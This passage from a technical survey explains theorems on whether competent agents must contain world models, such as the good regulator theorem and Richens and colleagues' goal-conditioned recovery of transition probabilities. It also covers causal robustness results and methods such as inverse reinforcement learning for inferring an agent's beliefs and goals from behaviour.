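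An optimal regulator may mix actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator takes one fixed action in each state, so its action R is a function of the state S. That function is all they mean by a "model". They acknowledge that "model" has so many possible definitions that one could seemingly make almost any claim true, including their title, by adjusting the definition.

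Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the good regulator theorem*, calls the title of the theorem's original paper perhaps the most misleading on any mathematics paper. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state, S, directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct, and a regulator that copied S to its output would count as a model. A predictable outcome can also be a bad one. Harwood repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F (177°C). The outcome has very low entropy, but the thermostat would be useless in a home.

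In Wentworth's repaired version, the regulator first receives data about the system and stores a summary. It is then given one of many possible games and must choose its action using only the summary and the game. Suppose that whenever two sets of data justify different beliefs about the system, the best action differs in at least one game. An optimal regulator must then store different summaries for them. If its summary also contains no more information than it needs, the summary must be equivalent to the probability of each system state given the data. This conclusion is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's because it concerns what the regulator stores.

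Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, drop the requirement for variety and define an agent's model relative to an observer. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from at least some starting conditions, the agent and its environment stay forever within the states that the observer considers good. They prove that the observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates as its sensors receive input. A different observer might attribute different beliefs to the same agent. The beliefs may also be trivial. For example, an observer could interpret a robot that always goes right as believing only that it is somewhere in the corridor. Since every successful regulator has a model in this sense, finding such a model doesn't distinguish an agent that knows a lot from one that knows almost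 nothing.

### What a controller has to observe

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put a number on the information that a controller needs. Their controller acts once on a system in an uncertain state X and leaves it in a state X′. The measure of success is the fall in entropy, ΔH = H(X) − H(X′), which obeys the bound

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C)

ΔH_blind is the largest fall in entropy that a controller could achieve without observing the system. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the state X and the controller's action C, or how many bits the action reveals about the state. Each bit of improvement over blind control therefore requires at least one bit of information about the state.

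The simplest example is a system with two equally likely states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either flip the state or leave it alone. Without a sensor, the controller can't make the state any more predictable. If it measures the state perfectly, it can flip every 1 and leave every 0, which reduces the entropy from one bit to zero. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, the sensor supplies 0.53 bits of information, and the entropy falls by the same amount.

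Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, bound how much a controller with a sensor can reduce a system's entropy by treating it as a collection of blind controllers. Once the controller has chosen an action, it acts like a blind controller facing only the states that lead to that choice. On average, these states have entropy H(X|C), and the action can reduce it by at most ΔH_blind. The total reduction is therefore at most H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_blind, where H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information between X and C. The proof requires ΔH_blind to be the largest reduction a blind controller can achieve from any starting distribution, because observing the system changes the distribution on which the controller acts.

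An observer can also use the bound in reverse. If a controller reduces entropy by more than any blind controller could, the excess is a lower bound on the information its actions carry about the current state. The n log m bits, by contrast, concern the transition function. The corridor robot scores zero on this measure. If it starts in a random cell, its position has log 5, or about 2.3, bits of entropy, and moving right for long enough removes nearly all of it without observing anything.

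A controller can also use its information badly. Touchette and Lloyd analyse one that reads an object's position through a noisy sensor and then shifts the object towards a target. If the noise has the same variance as the position, the reading carries half a bit of information about the position. A controller that shifts the object by the full measured distance to the target leaves the position as uncertain as before. One that shifts it by half that distance reduces the entropy by half a bit, the most that the bound allows. The fall in entropy alone would suggest that the first controller has no information, although both have the same sensor.

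## Recovering the transition function by giving the agent many goals

An optimal policy for one reward function reveals at most n log m bits, which amount to a set of comparisons between actions. A goal-conditioned policy selects actions for every goal, so an investigator can keep changing the goal until the agent's choices narrow down the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that this works for any agent that is good enough at a certain family of goals, and they give an algorithm that uses only the agent's first action for each goal.

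### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and never chooses at random. The corridor meets these conditions if the lift is removed and the robot keeps going after it reaches the charger.

A basic goal is a condition on the state or the action that must hold now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of basic goals that the agent must meet in order. For example, a maintenance robot might repair a machine through a series of actions, each of which must have the right result. A goal may also offer an alternative list, such as finding an engineer and then reporting the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of basic goals in its longest list.

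The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible P(success)

If the best policy succeeds 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. The name "failure rate" is slightly misleading, because an agent with a failure rate of zero will still often fail at a task that no policy can do reliably.

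### A bet on ten tries

Suppose an investigator wants to know the probability that "right" in cell 2 takes the robot to cell 3. The investigator offers the robot a choice of two tasks. The robot chooses the first by pressing "right", and completes it if at most k of its next ten attempts to move right from cell 2 succeed. It chooses the second by pressing "left", and completes it if more than k of the ten succeed. This first press only commits the robot to a task. The robot then goes to cell 2 and tries to move right, returning to cell 2 between tries, until it has made ten attempts.

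The robot can't influence the number of successes. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7 regardless of earlier outcomes, and there is no time limit, so the robot always gets back to cell 2 eventually. The number of successes therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the robot's only real decision is its first press.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first press |
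|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Left |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Left |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Right |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Right |

An optimal robot switches at k = 7. It would switch there for any success probability between about 0.64 and 0.74, so observing the switch narrows the true probability to that range. Raising k has the same effect as changing the price on the lift door.

The robot doesn't have to be perfect to switch at k = 7. Choosing the wrong task there would reduce its chance of success from 0.62 to 0.38, a shortfall of 38%, and the wrong choice at k = 6 would give a shortfall of 46%. Any robot with a failure rate below 0.38 must therefore switch at k = 7 too.

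To prove that no policy could beat these odds, Richens and colleagues imagine an extra action that instantly returns the agent to the state under test. Adding an option can't lower the best achievable chance of success. With this option, the agent has nothing left to decide after its first action, and its chance of success is exactly the binomial probability. An agent without the extra action can match that probability by walking back to the state under test, because it can reach any state from any other.

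The algorithm raises k until the agent switches, at a value called k*, and estimates the transition probability from k* and the number of tries, N. The proof of the general error bound uses k*/N, which gives 0.7 here, while the published algorithm uses (k* − ½)/N, which gives 0.65. The difference shrinks to zero as N grows. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible next state recovers the whole transition function.

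### How accurate the estimate is

For an agent with failure rate δ on goals up to depth n, the error in each estimated probability P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The first press counts as one sub-goal. Each attempt counts as two, one for reaching the state and taking the action and one for getting the required result, so N attempts need a depth of 2N + 1. A depth of 101 therefore allows 50 attempts. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound at that depth is √(0.42/90), or about 0.07.

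The bound follows from the agent's choices around the switch. At k*, it preferred "at most k*" successes, and one step earlier it preferred "k* or more". With a failure rate of δ, it can make these choices only if each outcome has probability at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). This is 0.5 for a perfect agent and 0.47 for one with δ = 0.1, so k* can't be far into either tail of the distribution. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, then puts k* within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of the average number of successes, NP. Dividing by N and substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives the formula.

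The actual error can be smaller than this guaranteed limit. In the example with 50 tries, switching anywhere other than at 35 successes would put the robot at least 19% below the best possible performance on some goal. A robot with δ = 0.1 must therefore switch at exactly 35, which gives an estimate of 0.7 with no error. Richens and colleagues also prove that when δ is small and n is large, the error scales as δ/√n plus a term in 1/n.

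The formula also applies to agents that perform badly. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.9) at depth 901, the estimate has the same error bound of 0.07. As long as δ is below 1, a large enough depth makes the estimate as accurate as desired.

### Agents that are good only at immediate goals

At a depth of 1, the denominator in the bound is zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better for an agent that is optimal only at immediate goals, which have the form "be in one of these states at the next step". Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to reach each set of states. In an environment where every action has the same effect, any choice is optimal, whatever the effect is. So any choices the agent makes are consistent with every possible value of any given transition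 probability.

Such choices can still shift an observer's expectations, as they did for the machine that an operator could oil.

### Testing the algorithm

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They used a simpler version of the algorithm, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. In the corridor, ten successes in a row have a probability of 0.028. Two failures in a row are more likely, at 0.09, but three are slightly less likely, at 0.027. An optimal robot therefore switches to the run of successes when the alternative is three failures, which gives an estimate of 0.72 for the probability of success.

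The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More experienced agents could handle deeper goals, and the error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was no more than 0.04. The error fell even though the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, and a single complete failure makes δ equal to 1.

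Nayebi proves a result that helps explain why the method still worked. It uses the average failure rate over all the either-or goals instead of the worst, and it allows the agent to choose at random. The average error in the recovered probabilities is then at most the sum of a term that shrinks as 1/√N, a smaller term in 1/N, and a term proportional to the average failure rate. The last term doesn't shrink as the number of tries grows, because an agent with a low average failure rate may still be badly wrong about a few transitions.

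The experiment used model-based agents, each of which estimated a transition function from its experience and planned with it. The algorithm had access only to the agents' policies, so the experiment tests whether the algorithm can recover a model that is known to be there. It doesn't show that model-free agents acquire world models.

The method seems to have recovered the agents' own models almost perfectly. Asking about deeper goals soon stopped reducing the error, and the remaining error was about what one would expect from inaccuracies in those models. In 10,000 random steps, an agent observes each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations gives an average error of about 0.03, close to the 0.031 in the table.

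### Random policies, hidden states and simpler goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the requirements that the agent be deterministic and see the full state. A stochastic agent puts some probability on each side of an either-or goal, and the investigator looks for the value of k at which the more probable side changes. This requires the agent's action probabilities, or enough repeated queries to estimate them.

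This works only if the failure rate is below one half. The two tasks' chances of success add up to one, so an agent that tossed a coin for every first action would succeed half the time. That is at least half as often as the best policy, so its failure rate would be at most 0.5, even though we could learn nothing from its choices.

The guarantee is also weaker. Cifuentes uses n for the number of tries rather than the depth, so a direct comparison with the earlier bound has to convert one into the other. With N for the number of tries and L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the error is at most

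√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N

For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and 50 tries (a depth of 101), this comes to about 0.11, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic agent.

The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or none of it. A blind robot in the corridor that presses buttons at random will eventually press "right" in cell 2 ten times. Each of those presses succeeds with probability 0.7, so the robot's odds are the same as if it could see. The only difficult decision is still the first press. Cifuentes points out that the robot could achieve its goal without knowing that it had.

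The result depends on goals that refer to the true state of the environment. If goals referred only to the agent's observations, and every state looked the same, the best policy wouldn't depend on the transition probabilities, so they couldn't be recovered from it. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal. Nayebi considers agents that see only part of the state and concludes that a low failure rate doesn't generally reveal the transition function, since different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour. This is compatible with the earlier result because Nayebi's tests refer to observations rather than the true state.

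Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The goal "at most seven successes in ten tries" expands into 968 sequential goals, one for each possible order of successes and failures. With 50 tries, the two sides of the choice together contain about 10¹⁵ orders. A choice between a run of successes and a run of failures needs only two sequences. If the agent is optimal at all such choices, the error shrinks as log N/N. The same rate holds for an imperfect deterministic agent with a failure rate below one half, although the proof then uses goals of depth 6N + 1 instead of 2N + 1.

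### Checking that the agent is competent

As with the n log m result, an investigator can use the error bound only if they know how close the agent comes to the best possible policy. Working that out usually requires the transition function they are trying to recover.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, add that an agent should not be expected to be competent at every goal. They prove that if a deterministic policy without memory is even slightly suboptimal, then for any failure rate below 1, it does worse than that rate allows on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. Small shortfalls can compound. For example, an agent that is 1% less likely than the best policy to achieve each of 100 independent steps has 37% of the best policy's chance of achieving them all.

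This is less damaging to the original theorem than it sounds. Richens and colleagues state the theorem for agents that are competent at every goal up to depth n, but their proof uses only the either-or goals for the transition in question. The investigator will therefore still get good estimates of the transitions whose goals the agent handles reliably, even if it fails at all other goals, but it is difficult to know which transitions those are.

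Lu and colleagues propose checking each transition separately. Their agent chooses between two goals, exactly r successes or exactly r + 1 successes in a fixed number of tries. In the corridor with ten tries, an optimal robot prefers seven successes to six, so the success probability is above 7/11, and seven to eight, so it is below 8/11. They certify the transition if its true probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply, after allowing for the agent's failure rate. At depth 100, they report an error bound of 0.67 percentage points for certified transitions, compared with 5.31 for the earlier theorem. Their bound is tighter than the theorem's when the failure rate is small and the depth moderate, but part of it is proportional to δ and doesn't shrink with depth.

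They also tried this in a maze with 625 cells, using an agent that planned with a partly learned model. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

Certification requires the true probability of each transition, or a good independent estimate of it, so it can't reveal how an unfamiliar environment works. It is useful to someone who has a trusted simulator and wants to know which parts of the environment an agent understands before relying on that agent. Lu and colleagues suggest a purely behavioural check as future work.

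### The true probabilities or the agent's beliefs

Suppose the investigator tests the robot that learned on a dry floor, where nine moves in ten succeeded. With ten tries, this robot switches at k = 9 instead of 7, and the algorithm returns 0.9, although the true probability in the slippery corridor is 0.7.

The theorem still holds, because this robot isn't competent. At k = 8 it bets on nine or more successes, which have a probability of 0.15, when it could have bet on eight or fewer, which have a probability of 0.85. Its failure rate is therefore at least 0.82, and for ten tries the error bound widens to about 0.35, well above the difference between 0.9 and 0.7. But the investigator can't detect this incompetence from the robot's choices, because a perfect robot on a dry floor would make the same ones. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that when an agent falls short on a set of goals,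 one can construct an incorrect model of the environment in which the same behaviour meets the required standard.

Richens and colleagues say they set out to recover the environment's true dynamics rather than the agent's own view of them. They also show that the same theorem and proof hold if the investigator assumes that the agent chooses nearly optimally according to its own model rather than the true environment. The algorithm then returns the agent's model, and 0.9 is the right answer for the robot from the dry floor.

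The calculation is the same in both cases, and only the assumption differs. The assumption about the agent's own model doesn't require anyone to know the true transition function, but it presupposes that the agent has a model and acts on it consistently, so it can't serve as evidence that the agent has one. It is still weaker than the assumptions of the traditional representation theorems, which require a complete ranking of the agent's options and strict rationality, because it allows the agent to plan imperfectly.

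If an investigator knows from other evidence that the floor's success probability is 0.7, an estimate of 0.9 from the robot's behaviour shows that the robot overestimates it by 0.2. Similarly, most of the error that remained at great depth in the 20-state experiment probably came from the agents' own models.

### Artificial goals and rare transitions

People don't normally ask a robot to attempt the same move ten times and ensure that at most seven attempts succeed. An agent that has never met such a goal may not understand it, and its first action will then provide no information about the environment. If its designers train it on such goals, they may teach it the probabilities they hope to find. As with Nayebi's bets, an agent can succeed at these goals by making only the distinctions that the goals depend on.

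Richens and colleagues reply that their two algorithms already use different sets of goals, and that they expect many other simple tasks would also be sufficient. They also note that researchers have built agents that follow arbitrary instructions in linear temporal logic, the formal language in which the theorem's goals are written. Those agents would be natural ones to test the algorithm on. However, the result for blind agents shows that an agent could do perfectly on these goals by getting the first action right and then moving at random, so competence at them doesn't establish that it can find its way around.

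The method is also hard to apply to large agents. An environment with 625 states and five actions has almost two million combinations of state, action and next state, though most are impossible in a maze. For an agent that browses the web or writes software, it isn't clear how to list the states. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a project on language-model agents, uses the theorem as part of an argument for training a separate model to simulate the agents' environments, rather than to extract a model from their behaviour.

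Rare events are a problem even in a small environment. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the most likely result of 50 tries is that it never happens. An optimal agent will therefore bet on "never", and the algorithm will return an estimate of zero. The absolute error is only 0.01, but the estimate would be useless to someone who wants to know whether the robot understands that one move in a hundred breaks its wheel. An optimal agent first bets on at least one occurrence at 69 tries, and testing this requires a goal depth of 139. For a probability of one in a million, the agent would need about 693,000 tries before it made that bet.

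Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited competence, or one that handles goals only up to a certain depth, may never need to learn about unlikely transitions. The investigator can give the agent deeper goals, but its behaviour is informative only if it is still competent at that depth.

### Information the agent may not use

A robot could also pass the whole test with a table that lists which button to press for each k, and such a table counts as a world model under Richens and colleagues' definition. They state that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan, and that it doesn't support deeper claims about what the agent knows.

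To show that a network uses a representation, researchers usually intervene on the network's activations and check that its behaviour changes as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues object that this test can also rest on an assumption, because expecting sensible behaviour after the intervention means assuming that the agent adapts competently to changes in its environment. They think this comes close to assuming that the agent has a causal model. The objection is strongest when an intervention fails, since the agent might have a model and still respond badly. When the behaviour changes as predicted, the researcher has observed the adaptation and doesn't have to assume it.

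### Agents that adapt to changes in the environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) vary the environment instead of the goal. The agent receives a description of each change but gets no chance to practise. They prove that an agent that still chooses well after a large enough range of changes must have learned which variables cause which, and how strongly.

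For example, suppose the charger's lamp is on exactly when current flows, which is half the time. A robot sees the lamp on and can either take a payment of 0.8 or make a bet that pays 1 if current is flowing. It should bet, because a lit lamp guarantees current. An engineer then announces that, with probability q, someone is keeping the lamp on whether or not current flows.

If the current lights the lamp, holding the lamp on has no effect on the current. A lit lamp then means that current is flowing with probability 1/(1 + q), and the robot should stop betting once q is above 0.25. But if the lamp's switch lets the current through, holding the lamp on keeps the current flowing, and the robot should bet at every value of q. Whether the robot ever stops betting shows the direction of causation. The value of q at which it stops shows how often current flows. If current flowed 60% of the time,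 the robot should stop at 0.375.

Richens and Everitt apply the same idea to the general case. They vary the probability of each change, find the points at which the best decision switches, and calculate the causal model from them. An optimal agent's decisions reveal the exact model of everything that affects its reward, including variables it can't observe. An imperfect agent's decisions reveal an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links. When the agent's shortfall in reward is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also tested the method on simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables.

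They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a particular treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to find out how it changes what their symptoms indicate. To keep making good decisions on this ward and every other ward with its own treatments, the doctor must know how treatments, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

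The converse also holds, since an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to choose well after such changes. Causal knowledge is therefore both necessary and sufficient for this kind of adaptability. But the proof requires a very large range of changes, including changes to every relevant variable in the environment and combinations of them at every probability. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can adapt to fewer changes to reveal part of the causal model.

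Their proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis or a robot bets on a lamp. This assumption excludes most reinforcement learning, where actions change the state. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect the environment, such as a robot that moves around a factory and handles tools.

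Nayebi shows that even a complete transition function doesn't generally determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the robot tries to move right and slips. We may know that "right" and "left" each work seven times in ten, but not whether "left" would have worked at that moment. "Left" would also have failed if the slip came from a wet patch under the wheels, but it might have succeeded if each button has its own faulty motor.

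In these theorems, the investigator gives the agent its goal or tells it what has changed. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes the task easier, so an agent that adapts without being told must know at least as much. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) examines what such an agent must keep in memory. Suppose two buildings have identical corridors, except that the buttons in cell 4 do opposite things, and the robot can tell the buildings apart only by a sign at the entrance. To do nearly as well as possible in both, it must arrive in cell 4 with different memories, because the same memory would lead to the same choice of button. Yamin and colleagues prove a lower bound on how different the memories must be, which rises as the agent gets closer to optimal. For an exactly optimal agent, the memories from the two buildings can't overlap.

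## Inferring an agent's beliefs from logged behaviour

An observer who has only a log can't choose the agent's goals or the situations it faced. The same actions can fit many combinations of belief and goal. If an agent walks past a door without trying the handle, it may believe the door is locked, or its goal may be to avoid the room behind it.

An observer can weigh these explanations with Bayes' rule. Each combination of a goal g and a history of beliefs b starts with some weight. The observer multiplies it by the probability that an agent with that goal and those beliefs would have taken each recorded action:

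P(g, b | a₁…a_T) ∝ P(g, b) × P(a₁|b₀, g) × … × P(a_T|b_{T−1}, g)

Suppose an agent either wants to enter a room or wants to avoid it, believes the door is either locked or unlocked, and acts on its goal and belief nine times in ten. If all four combinations start out equally likely, seeing the agent walk past the door reduces the probability of "wants to enter, thinks it is unlocked" from 25% to 4%. The other three rise to only 32% each, so the observer has learned very little. Then someone comes out of the room, showing the agent that the door is unlocked, and it turns back and goes in. The probability that it wanted to enter but had thought the door was locked rises to 75%. The second action is more informative because the agent's belief had changed while its goal had not.

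*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses this rule to weigh every combination of goal and starting state, and simplifies the calculation by assuming that the agent knows the true state. This assumption suits an observer who knows less than the agent, but it means the method can't be used to detect when the agent is mistaken about the state.

### Mistaking a belief for a preference

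Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for inferring goals from a log. It looks for a reward function that would explain the recorded actions. Most versions allow for mistakes by assuming that the agent takes better actions more often:

P(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a′)

Q(s,a) is the future reward the agent expects after taking action a in state s, and the sum covers all available actions. These methods usually calculate Q from the real transition function, which assumes that the agent's beliefs about the environment are correct.

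This can lead the observer to the wrong goal. The robot that learned on a dry floor still believes that 90% of its moves succeed. In the slippery corridor, it can walk the whole way or take the lift, which carries a penalty of six units. It expects a penalty of 4.4 units for walking, so according to the formula it will walk 83% of the time. A robot that knew the true success rate of 70% would walk only 57% of the time. An observer who assumes that the robot's beliefs are accurate will conclude that it has an aversion to the lift worth 1.27 units.

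Doubling the length of the corridor would distinguish the false belief from a dislike of the lift. The false belief would then make the robot underestimate the penalty for walking by 2.54 units, while the dislike would still be equivalent to an extra penalty of 1.27 units for taking the lift. Changing the actual penalty for the lift wouldn't distinguish them, because both lead to the same behaviour whatever that penalty is.

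### Estimating the dynamics an agent assumes

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) estimate the reward function and the transition function together, because a policy depends on both. They aim to learn from less data by using the agent's choices, as well as the logged transitions, as evidence about the environment. Their framework includes the agent's own beliefs about the dynamics, but their algorithm and experiments require those beliefs to match the real dynamics.

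Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, drop that requirement. They assume that the observer knows the reward for several training tasks, and they search for the transition function T that makes the agent's actions most likely. T and the agent's values must satisfy

Q(s,a) = Σ T(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

where R is the known reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, and V(s′) = log Σ exp Q(s′,a′) is the value of the next state. T describes what the agent expected to happen, so it doesn't have to match the transitions in the log.

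Logs from a single task are not enough to identify an agent's beliefs, even when the observer knows the reward. If an agent is trying to reach a charger, the algorithm could explain any behaviour by inferring that the agent believes every action leads straight to the charger. Logs from tasks with different targets rule this out, because the same transition function has to fit all of them. Reddy and colleagues also try restricting which beliefs the algorithm can infer. They assume that the agent may be wrong about which action has which effect, but that it expects only effects that some available action could really produce.

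They first tested the method on simulated users with badly mistaken beliefs, in a grid world and in a continuous navigation task. The method recovered those beliefs accurately, and more training tasks made it more accurate. In another grid-world experiment, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to find the users' goals when it assumed their beliefs were correct, but succeeded when it used the recovered beliefs. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

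Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity. The method explained their actions with a model in which the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistance program used that model to infer where a player expected each action to take the craft, then chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. They also took 84 actions a minute, up from 18.

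Nobody knows what the players believed about the game's physics, so the success of the assistance only indirectly supports the inferred model of their beliefs. A player with slow reactions might also act as though the game were slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people who know the real dynamics may plan with a simpler model because the full calculation is too hard. The method therefore recovers the beliefs that best explain the behaviour, assuming the players planned well, and these may not be the beliefs they held.

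Another approach is to estimate an agent's goals and beliefs together, starting with a prior distribution over how accurate its model of the environment is. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) do this in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the corridor example, a strong prior in favour of accurate beliefs would lead the observer to attribute the robot's extra walking to a dislike of the lift. With a weak prior, inaccurate beliefs would also remain a possible explanation.

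A known bias can make an agent's goal easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a hole. A rational agent keeps away whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer cannot infer their values from its path. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer can infer which one is larger, but only if they know that the agent is over-optimistic.

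### Does simplicity settle the matter?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't identify the right explanation of an agent's behaviour by choosing the simplest. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and false beliefs. Their no-free-lunch theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward function.

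More data can't help, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows the whole policy. Watching the robot in a longer corridor separated a false belief from a dislike only on the assumption that the robot plans the same way in both corridors, which the theorem doesn't require.

Three explanations fit any policy at all:

- The agent values nothing and follows the policy regardless.
- The agent gets a reward for doing exactly what the policy prescribes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
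- The agent gets a penalty for doing what the policy prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must generate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The three explanations above add only a few instructions to the policy, so they are among the simplest possible. Reversing both the goal and the planner of any explanation also adds very little. For example, a robot that pursues the charger could instead be described as wanting to avoid the charger and being perfectly bad at getting what it wants. False beliefs could produce the same reversal. A robot that wanted to avoid the charger would also press "right" in every cell if it believed that its two buttons were swapped and never learned otherwise.

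The weaker part of the argument is the claim that the correct explanation is much more complex than these. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. They point out that human biases are intricate, that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive a person's goals from behaviour. But a very complex explanation can still be the shortest one available. If goals and beliefs generate a person's behaviour, the shortest program for that behaviour may contain them. The three explanations above would then have to include that program too, which would make them slightly longer than the correct one.

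*Preferences and biases, the information argument* restates the case against simplicity by arguing that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their full policy, so the rest must come from somewhere else. This doesn't answer the objection, because a short program can also contain information that its output doesn't reveal. The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss. It is at most a few symbols longer than the correct one, and the difference depends on the programming language, so length is a poor basis for deciding whether an agent wants something or wants to avoid it.

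Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the task may still be possible. People often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation, and an algorithm could use similar ones. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated agents. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows its reward in some of the tasks. They then trained a neural network to imitate the agent's planning. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned so imprecisely that an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the agent did better.

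The choice between explanations of an agent's policy matters when an observer wants to know the agent's beliefs, or how it would act if they changed. An observer who only wants to predict what the agent will do in familiar situations can use any explanation that fits the policy, since they all give the same predictions there. The designers of an artificial agent usually know what reward they trained it on, which removes much of the ambiguity if the agent pursues that reward.

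### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage proved a theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that seems to contradict all this, because it derives both beliefs and goals from choices. In Savage's framework, an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world, and the agent ranks all possible acts. The ranking must obey certain axioms. For example, if two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states must not affect which act the agent prefers. Savage proved that there is then exactly one probability distribution P, and one utility function u apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that the agent prefers act f to act g exactly when

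E_P[u(f)] > E_P[u(g)]

The theorem thus assigns beliefs to any sufficiently consistent chooser, whether or not they are true.

Savage's theorem avoids the ambiguity in part by requiring a ranking of every act, including imaginary ones, whereas a log contains only the choices the agent faced. The theorem also describes the agent as maximising utility, although an agent that minimised −u would rank the acts the same way.

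The probabilities are unique only if a consequence is worth the same in every state. Suppose a robot's charger is behind a door, and the robot is indifferent between getting a spare battery if the door is locked and getting one if it is unlocked. Savage's theorem gives the robot a probability of 1/2 that the door is locked. But if a battery is worth twice as much to the robot when it can't reach its charger, the same indifference implies a probability of 1/3, and we can't tell from its choices alone which is right.

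### Predicting choices in a new environment

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) instead assume that the agent's beliefs are correct in the environment where it trained, and ask what this implies about its choices in other environments.

A structural causal model represents the agent's beliefs, with each variable a function of other variables and of hidden factors. The claim is only that the agent's behaviour fits such a model, not that the agent contains one. Utility ranges from 0 to 1, and the agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to the model. The observer sees the agent's inputs, decisions and outcomes, and the utility it received.

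Their central assumption is grounding, which means that the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in training:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

P_d(V) is the real distribution of the recorded variables V when the agent takes decision d, and P̂_d(V) is the distribution the agent expects. Assuming that the two are equal might be reasonable for an agent trained by reinforcement learning in that environment. The observer can estimate P_d(V) only if the agent tried every decision in every situation at least occasionally.

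*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) shows why this kind of variation matters for learning the environment's dynamics from a log. If a car always pulls away when its neighbour does, a model may mistake the neighbour's movement for the cause and miss the traffic light. Ghosh replaced some of the experts' actions with random ones, and errors in the recovered causal structure fell as the share of random actions rose.

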